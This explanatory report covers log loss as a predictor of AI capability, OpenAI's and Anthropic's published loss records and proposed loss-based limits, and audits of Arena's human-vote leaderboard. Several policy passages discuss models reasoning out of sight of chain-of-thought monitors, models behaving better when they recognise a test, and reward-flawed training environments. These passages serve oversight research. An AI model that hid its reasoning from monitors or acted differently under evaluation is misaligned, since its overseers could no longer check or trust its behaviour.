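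However, their results did not support a straight line. Newer coding models showed no clear correlation on Huang and colleagues' original coding tests. On a broader set of tests, the logarithm of the average score had a correlation of −0.956 with bits per character. On this curve, equal drops in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor, so they add more points to a high score than to a low one. Scores cannot keep growing that way because they stop at 100%.

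The different shapes may be parts of one S-shaped curve, like the logistic curve for pass rates. Near the bottom of such a curve, scores look flat and then grow by a roughly constant factor. In the middle they follow a nearly straight line, and near the top they level off. If the shapes are parts of one curve, a straight line fitted to today's models would poorly predict the scores of much weaker or stronger ones.

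### Causes that loss and performance share

Loss and performance can be correlated without one causing the other. Larger models trained on more text tend to have both lower loss and higher scores, and so do newer models. Du and colleagues' experiment helps separate these causes. Among models trained on the same text, size made little difference to performance when their loss was equal.

The relationship between compression and performance depends on the training data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one part of the training at a time. Changing the data shifted the curve that relates loss on general text to loss on test answers. Changing the tokenizer, model size or design had much less effect, even when they replaced a Transformer with Mamba, a very different design. Two models trained on different data can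 therefore predict ordinary text equally well but differ in how well they predict answers to questions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured performance as loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, one Mamba model never did better than guessing, even though its loss kept falling along the expected curve. Their result is strong evidence that the two kinds of loss move together, but weaker evidence about accuracy.

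Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the link between equal loss and equal ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and assume it holds when the training data stays the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this assumption. Models of different sizes, trained on a limited collection of text expanded in different ways, fell on a single curve of average task performance against bits per byte.

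Even with the same data, better compression does not always go with better performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes models that differed in weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, models with similar pretraining loss sometimes performed differently, and some with lower loss did worse. The weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best model after fine-tuning.

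Tokenizers can also change bits per byte without changing ability. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) shows this with untrained models that give every token equal probability. Their MMLU accuracy was 22.95% with every vocabulary size, because they always chose the first option, but their loss on the answers ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte. Each token takes $\log_2(\text{vocabulary size})$ bits in these models, so a larger vocabulary increases the bits per token but usually reduces the number of tokens. The score depends on the balance between the two. Among trained models that differed in their tokenizers, loss and task scores had only weak, noisy correlations. This is consistent with the strong correlations across very different models, because noise easily hides small differences in loss.

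### From base models to finished agents

Most of this evidence concerns base models, but people mostly use post-trained ones. Developers want to know which base model is worth the cost of post-training, and ordinary coding tests may not predict this. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ranked ten open base models by the scores of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. They compared this ranking with the base models' ranking on HumanEval, which tests short programs. The Spearman correlation was −0.39, on a scale from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite orders.

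Loss tracked post-trained scores far better when it was measured on the right text. Yu and colleagues recorded stronger models' successful attempts at software problems, then replayed each attempt and reran the problem's tests after every code change to find the decisive step, the first after which the tests passed. They gave each base model everything before that step and measured its bits per byte on the action that solved the problem. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.964 with the post-trained scores. Using every step of the attempts gave 0.915, a difference of only a few changes of position among ten models.

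The developers of these ten models used different post-training methods, which could have affected the ranking. Yu and colleagues therefore gave three of the base models identical fine-tuning:

| Base model | Bits per byte on decisive actions | SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.149 | 28.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.100 | 53.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.092 | 61.2% |

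The order matched again, though three models are too few to estimate how strong the relationship is. Other AI models wrote the decisive actions in the text, so a base model trained on similar AI-written code could have an advantage beyond any difference in ability.

### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Even if loss ranks models well at one moment, the same loss may not mean the same ability a year later, because developers can improve post-training or let models reason for longer before answering, without changing the base model. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, late November 2026) estimates how much open models had improved in this way. It covers 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. These were all the reasoning models with a known base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index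 (ECI), except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for Ivanov's computer.

Ivanov measured each base model's log loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, on text newer than any of the models' training data. The analysis then fitted the equation

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{base-model log loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

to the finished models' scores. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI among the 19 models. The last term gives the improvement at a fixed loss, which came to 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. In other words, if two models have base models with equal loss but one came out a year later, the later one should score about 7 points higher.

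Over roughly the same period, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code or a mixture of other material. It changed more in some stricter checks, such as using models from only one developer, but 52% stayed within every check's error margin.

This matters for OpenAI's suggestion of pacing AI development by capping how low a model's loss may go. A cap would stop the progress that comes with falling loss, but developers could still raise ability at a fixed loss. If those gains continued at 6.9 points a year, progress would run at about half its previous pace, so Ivanov concludes that a cap could "at most halve" it. Allowing for the interval, the remaining pace could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters of the original.

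Several things could bias the 52%. Newer models tend to have lower loss, which makes the effects of loss and release date hard to separate with only 19 models. If the loss figures contain random error, the fit will tend to underestimate the effect of loss and overestimate the effect of release date, which would make the 6.9 points too high. Some error is likely, because losses on individual sets of text did not always agree closely. The comparison also divides a trend across models of all sizes by a trend among the record-holders. If small models gained more from new post-training methods than the leaders did, the 52% would be too high.

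The date term also combines every change that raised ECI scores without lowering the loss. Better post-training is one, but developers may also have chosen training data more similar to the benchmarks. The 6.9 points therefore do not measure post-training alone, although they are still a guide to what a loss cap would leave unaffected.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Their developers may devote a different share of their effort to post-training, and some of the progress in open models may come from copying methods that closed laboratories had already developed. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis for closed models without the base models' losses on the same text.

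A cap would also change the developer behaviour that the estimate reflects. Developers who couldn't lower the loss further would have a strong reason to move money and researchers into post-training and longer reasoning, which could push the gain above 6.9 points a year. But those methods might stop yielding improvements without better base models, and the gain would then shrink. We can't tell from the 19 models which effect would be larger, because their developers were free to improve both the base models and these methods at once.

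## The loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had few loss figures for the leading closed models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record, while acknowledging that it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's record. They also used the posts to argue about policy. Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on limits based partly on log loss, while Kaplan thinks a limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes models more capable.

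### OpenAI's figures

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe OpenAI's record as the log losses of 13 base models on one fixed set of held-out text from the company's codebase. Two Chinese news reports give figures for eight of these models. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) gives approximate losses for the two oldest models, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives losses for the other six.

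| Model | Log loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Equivalent probability of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

A model that gave every actual next token the probability in the last column would have the loss in the second column. All these losses are far below 1.69 nats, the floor in the Chinchilla scaling law. They can be lower because that floor depends on the text and the tokenizer, and code is often easier to predict than ordinary prose.

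Two outside readers interpreted the chart differently. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Raschka takes the chart as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued. Both can be right because they are describing different years. Loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, and Cotra and Denain estimate that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

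Pachocki links specific loss values to abilities. In 虎嗅网's account, models with losses below 0.8 brought transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and when the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began appearing one after another in the company's internal chat. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

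Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't predict what they will be. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's 2026 releases, it would go from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

The link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematical discovery comes from a single company's history, which cannot isolate the effect of the loss because OpenAI was also improving its post-training while the loss fell. The 0.76 figure applies only to OpenAI's test text, just as Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 applied only to theirs.

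The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small test set affects comparisons between models less than it affects the losses themselves, because every model predicts the same text and much of the sampling error cancels, but a bias that favours newer models would not cancel.

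Ord's other criticism concerns such a bias. Developers now emphasize code more in training, so newer models may predict code better without being more capable in general. The kind of text made little difference to Ivanov's estimate, but that estimate used other developers' models, and none were tested on OpenAI's private code. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of that code, later ones could have a further advantage.

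### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki argues for tracking loss because, in his view, most of the techniques AI developers use harness intelligence that a model has already gained by learning to predict a very large body of data. Progress in prediction would then be the main source of new and surprising abilities.

According to 机器之心, Pachocki sees practical advantages in loss as a measure because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and does not saturate as easily as ordinary benchmarks. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may carry its own risks.

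A limit on loss also has the advantage of working the same way whether people or AI systems devise the training methods. OpenAI expects AI to do more of this work. 虎嗅网 reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If AI systems find ways to train better models with less computation, models could improve without exceeding a limit on computation, but a limit on loss would still apply.

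In the central passage, which Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. They would then set another limit and another milestone. Pachocki also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, on how to test such models and how to challenge the arguments for their safety.

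Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before it answers. An OpenAI study published on 10 November found that as loss falls, models can do more complex reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI had already found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor in some respects, according to 虎嗅网. This is a reason to base the limit on loss, because the progress that lowers loss also weakens the main tool for checking what models are doing.

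Davidmanheim reports that three OpenAI employees replied to early criticism of the post by saying that it was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for different tokenizers would not be hard. Larsen and colleagues write that the post does not specify who would decide whether a developer had crossed a limit.

They also list the four difficulties that Pachocki names:

- Developers' losses are hard to compare.
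- A loss does not correspond to any particular test of what a model can do, so it does not tell a developer which safeguards to add.
- Loss does not reflect advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor.

The third difficulty is much the same as Kaplan's first objection, so the two labs disagree less about what loss measures than about how much a limit should depend on it. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Reasoning step by step can turn a wrong answer into a right one without changing the base model's log loss.

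### Anthropic's figures

Several commentators praised OpenAI's openness, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own losses or explain why they were a poor measure. On 4 December, Kaplan published the losses and explained why he considered them a poor measure. Anthropic's curve starts at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and falls to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, according to 机器之心. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet then each had a loss of 0.279, the last in February 2025.

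In 2026 the loss fell again, to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. The record also includes three unreleased models, with losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. The November model is the strongest in use inside the company.

Kaplan warns that each lab uses its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the loss curves (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The labs' tokenizers also differ. Anthropic's best model has a lower loss than OpenAI's (0.225 against 0.732), but that does not show that it predicts text better.

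Changing the unit doesn't affect the percentage change in loss, because it multiplies every loss on a curve by the same number. The loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. These similar percentages could represent very different gains, because the two texts have different floors and nobody knows either one. GPT-6.2 Astra has removed 59% of GPT-3.5's excess loss if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, but 39% if the floor is 0.4. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's text.

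For a direct comparison, both labs would need to run their base models on the same new text and report bits per byte. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put together a shared dataset fairly easily. Mowshowitz is content to begin without one, because the change between a company's successive models is the most important information at first.

### The same loss, very different abilities

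Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The first objection to using it as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The post compares loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to show how much this matters. Losses in the table below are comparable only within each half.

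| Model | Log loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
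| Unreleased (August 2026) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased (September 2026) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the AECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Kaplan also raised this problem.

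Anthropic's Sonnet models also improved with no change in loss, gaining 10.5 points in the eight months from June 2024 to February 2025. That is faster than the 6.9 points a year Ivanov estimated for open models at a fixed loss, although the AECI and Epoch's index are not directly comparable. Both sets of examples come from the period when developers were first turning chatbots into reasoning models, so they may reflect an unusually large one-time gain.

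Loss tracks AECI more closely in the later rows. Among Anthropic's seven models from Fable 5 onwards, the model with lower loss has the higher AECI in 20 of the 21 pairs. The exception is Opus 5.5, which has a higher loss than the unreleased August model but also a higher AECI. This is consistent with loss ranking models well while post-training changes gradually, and badly when developers find a powerful new way to use the base model. It doesn't prove that lower loss produced the gains, because ordering the models by date would rank them about as well.

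机器之心 notes that Anthropic calculates the AECI and tests Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore partly reflect this difference in configuration. Comparisons among OpenAI's own models avoid that problem, but they could still favour o3 over GPT-4.5 if the index relies heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, since reinforcement learning works especially well on these.

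None of this refutes the broader version of the proposal, because Pachocki wrote of limits based on loss "and other measurements". But those limits would have to rely heavily on the other measurements.

### When a loss becomes a target

The second objection is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. This usually inflates benchmark scores, since developers want their models to look strong. A limit on loss would reverse the incentive, because a developer near the limit would benefit from a loss that made its model look weaker than it was.

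Kaplan argues that this distortion would have almost no downside for a developer. Ordinary training choices can raise a model's measured loss without making the product worse, and neither customers nor employees have any direct use for a low loss. Making a model look weak on a broad index of abilities is much harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, and auditors would have a better chance of catching a false report, according to 机器之心.

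A developer might distort the measure without intending to cheat, for example by adopting a new training method for good technical reasons that also raises the loss. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the most blatant cases of gaming the measure, but they think it could be unclear in others what counts as gaming. Besides inspecting the code and data, auditors might have to give the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues also hope that developers would revise the standard as problems were found.

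Commenters on the proposal's forum thread disagreed about how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman thought a developer could surely raise its perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that a developer could easily sabotage its result on a given dataset, but thought perplexity was harder to game than most other plausible measures.

An index is accurate only if models do their best on the tests, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them. A finished model could behave differently in a test than in use, even if its developer reports every result honestly. A base model's log loss is less prone to this sort of error because it is calculated directly from the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed text.

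### More reinforcement learning, and more risk

Kaplan's third objection is that developers who could not improve their base models under a cap would probably take smaller, cheaper ones and train them with much more reinforcement learning. They might even move some ordinary next-token training into that later stage, where a limit on pretraining would not apply.

Kaplan believes that this would make AI systems less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. A mistake in one of them can reward the wrong behaviour, which heavy training then strengthens. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. A strong base model, on the other hand, seems to generalize better from training meant to align it with its developer's intentions.

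To support that last claim, Kaplan published scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The models appear in order from the smallest and weakest base model to the largest and strongest.

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
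| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The score falls by 16% from the first model to the last. Kaplan describes this as preliminary evidence and says an important problem is that Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be facing a test. Some of its good behaviour could therefore be a response to being tested.

The comparison also covers only four models, and it addresses only half of the objection. It varies the strength of the base model while the post-training stays broadly similar. A cap would do roughly the opposite, holding the base model fixed while developers added reinforcement learning. An experiment could test this by giving copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning and auditing each copy. The incidents that Anthropic traced to flawed environments are more relevant, but they show that bad environments cause trouble, which doesn't quite show that more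 reinforcement learning does.

OpenAI, by contrast, worries that better base models can do more reasoning out of sight. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts OpenAI's findings and adds one from Anthropic, that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. Kaplan responds that the models used as monitors can improve along with the models they watch, and that capping pretraining but not reinforcement learning would be riskier. Whether monitors can keep up has to be tested separately, because the loss curves do not measure it.

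### Loss compared with computing power

The two labs agree that the amount of computation used to train a model has become a poor guide to its ability, which matters for regulation. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Anthropic had already said, in a note posted by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below that level but that future models would be much bigger.

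According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in ability, which makes loss a much better indicator than total training computation. The two curves offer some support for this. Anthropic's loss fell by 15% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, more computation can remove only 8% of the loss of a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, so more computation alone could not have produced a fall of that size. The comparison is rough, because the text is different and McCandlish's statement covers only most of the 2026 models. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation, which would help to separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs.

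California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to define the frontier models they regulate. Kaplan thinks a developer could keep making frontier models without any training run above that level, even with no restriction on its internal research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold to $10^{25}$, according to 机器之心. The total computing power used in a single training run is no longer a useful indicator, but Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

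### Kaplan's alternative and other replies

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures taken after training: a general capability index such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved in it. These choices reflect both companies' greatest worry, that AI systems will improve themselves without human oversight.

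The added measures fill the gap that reinforcement learning leaves, but they lack some of loss's advantages. Developers can calculate an index only for a finished model, after the potentially risky stage of training. Benchmarks in the index also saturate, so someone has to keep adding harder ones. A measure of research speed-up is even harder to define, and developers would have to collect much of the data themselves.

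Two arrangements would help enforce the limits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with access similar to an employee's, who could examine models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that developers wait a number of days after finishing a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities, which would leave time to test it. According to 机器之心, Amodei also announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

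Lorica likewise thinks that the share of model development done by AI, and progress in monitoring these systems, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Stein-Perlman goes further and considers it a mistake to limit which models developers may create, whatever the measure, because developers would keep finding better training methods during a pause and could use them all at once afterwards, and because nobody can reliably tell when it is safe to resume. Stein-Perlman would prefer caps on computing power or, failing that, delays before deployment.

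Larsen and colleagues also worry about unused methods, and add that other companies or governments could steal them. They suspect that post-training alone may already be enough to turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human, and that this system could then help build stronger ones despite the cap. They still favour the proposal, because the delay would be harmful only if a later burst of progress did more damage than the extra time was worth, and because a modest first standard could make stricter ones easier to agree on. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

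## Ratings from human votes: what audits of live arenas found

People who vote on answers judge the finished product, whereas log loss describes a base model before post-training. The largest public collection of such votes comes from Arena, which opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Because AI companies advertise their positions on its leaderboard, outside researchers have examined how the site collects votes and what conclusions its rankings can support.

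### From a vote to a rating

Anyone can type a prompt on the site, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model is clearly better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it discards conversations that mention a model or its developer. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes don't count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

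The platform decides which models voters compare. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most. In a simulation based on real votes, random pairing needed 54% more votes than the rule to estimate every pair's win rate equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings. Their fit gives less weight to votes from pairs that the rule chooses often, so that those pairs don't dominate the ratings.

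The site first used game-by-game Elo updates, then switched to a maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the details. As in Zermelo's method, a tie counts as one win and one loss. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, anchors the scale at a fixed 1,114 points. The confidence intervals come from a formula that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right. These intervals measure how precisely the votes determine the ratings, but not how well one number per model represents people's preferences.

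Arena also publishes a rank spread for each model, from its best possible rank to its worst. The best is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and the worst is one more than the number of other models whose intervals overlap its own or lie entirely above it. Two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles since March 2026, and it began counting those votes in May. These battles involve longer and harder prompts, and visitors must choose a winner or skip. Visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added terms to the fit to correct for both.

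### Adjusting for style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate this effect from the quality of the content. They added four features of each answer to the regression: its length in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The log-odds that model A beats model B become

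$$\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\frac{x_{A,k}-x_{B,k}}{x_{A,k}+x_{B,k}}$$

where $\theta$ is a model's strength, $x_{A,k}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 extra tokens matter much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

Suppose the length coefficient is 0.4 and one model's answers are always three times as long as another's. The fraction is then 0.5, and length adds 0.2 to the log-odds, or about 35 rating points. If the model with longer answers leads by 50 points in the ordinary fit, it leads by about 15 after the adjustment.

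When Li and colleagues applied the method, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect.

The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes the answer both longer and better. They had only observational data on votes, so they could not tell how much of the effect of length came from voters preferring long answers for their length alone, and they proposed randomised trials to find out. The four features also don't cover flattery, confidence or tone, so any advantage from these stays in a model's rating.

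### The leaderboard in November 2026

The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November drew on 9,241,799 votes and ranked 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501. Under the Elo formula, that 26-point lead gives Gemini an expected score of 54% against Claude. The top 15 models were within 34 points of each other, compared with about 46 early in the year.

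A slightly older table from Arena also gives 95% intervals:

| Place | Model | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

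The votes separate some of the top models well enough to identify a leading group, but not well enough to put most of the top 20 in order. The 22-point gap between first and fifth is about four standard errors, more than the 2.73 needed when comparing the best and worst of five. But the 4-point gap between first and second is less than one standard error, and the tenth model could rank anywhere from 4th to 21st.

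Differences between generations are much clearer. The original GPT-4 from March 2023 is rated 1288 in the same table, so the fit predicts that Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 80% against it.

Easy prompts may compress the ratings at the top because they produce ties. Arena also publishes the table without ties, which removes about 24% of the top models' votes. The gap between first and tenth place then grows from 29 points to 36. This gives the first-place model an expected score of 55% against the tenth, so preferences between the top models are still close to even among voters who picked a winner. Recorded ties therefore explain only a small part of the crowding. Some voters may have picked a winner despite seeing no real difference, and removing ties does not correct for those votes.

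### Private tests and the best of many

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of the site. The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers, with 5,800 battles they collected from the live site between January and March 2025. They disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

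Developers could test unreleased models on Arena under code names and publish scores only for the ones they released. In the three months of live data, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

When only the best of several scores is published, it tends to be too high, because the top variant is likely to have been lucky. If 27 equally good variants each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will average about 20 points above their true strength. More votes reduce this bias, as the table shows for equally good variants. The vote counts are estimated from the widths of Arena's intervals in November 2026.

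| Variants tested | 900 votes each (standard error 10) | 2,200 votes each (standard error 6) | 14,000 votes each (standard error 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 9 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 12 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |

At the time of the audit, Arena could list a model after 2,000 votes. A 12-point bias would have mattered little in 2023, when models' ratings were further apart, but on the 22 November 2026 leaderboard it would lift the tenth model to third.

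Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site by submitting the same model, Aya Vision 8B, under two names. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between the two results. Two versions of Aya Vision 32B with different strengths scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap between the identical models is little more than ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals are wide enough to produce an average gap of about 12 points. The 38-point gap between the 32B versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably includes a real difference.

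### The platform's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the audit. It objects most strongly to a simulation in which testing many variants raised the best score by 100 points or more, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily. The audit's figures also conflict, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in the summary but about 50 from 20 in the detailed account. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 12 or 13 points expected from selection alone when the variants are equally good.

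LMArena adds that the bias fades as new people vote on the released model. This is true as long as people keep voting. If a model's rating is 12 points too high by chance after 2,200 votes, another 2,200 would reduce the expected error to 6 points, and another 20,000 would reduce it to about 1.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a distortion. Real variants differ in quality. If their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has a standard error of 10, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 45 points above the average. Around 36 of those points reflect a higher true rating, and 9 are luck. LMArena considers the 36 points a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are finding the model that Arena's voters like best, which may not be better for anything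 else.

Results for Llama 4 suggest that such a difference can be large. In a sample ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, based on votes released in July 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick is 6 points above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the November 2026 table, the released version is 82 points below Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison is rough because the votes differ and the sample ranking doesn't adjust for style, but the gap is far too large to come from selecting a lucky score.

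LMArena also denies giving large companies special treatment. It writes that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It adds that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI.

In September 2025, Arena began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had been on the site anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. This addresses the risk that a released model's score was lucky, but the scores of unreleased variants can still be hidden. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit each developer to a few private variants at a time, perhaps three. Arena's FAQ still says that only models the developer decides to release can join the public leaderboard.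 Arena also earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to keep private testing attractive.

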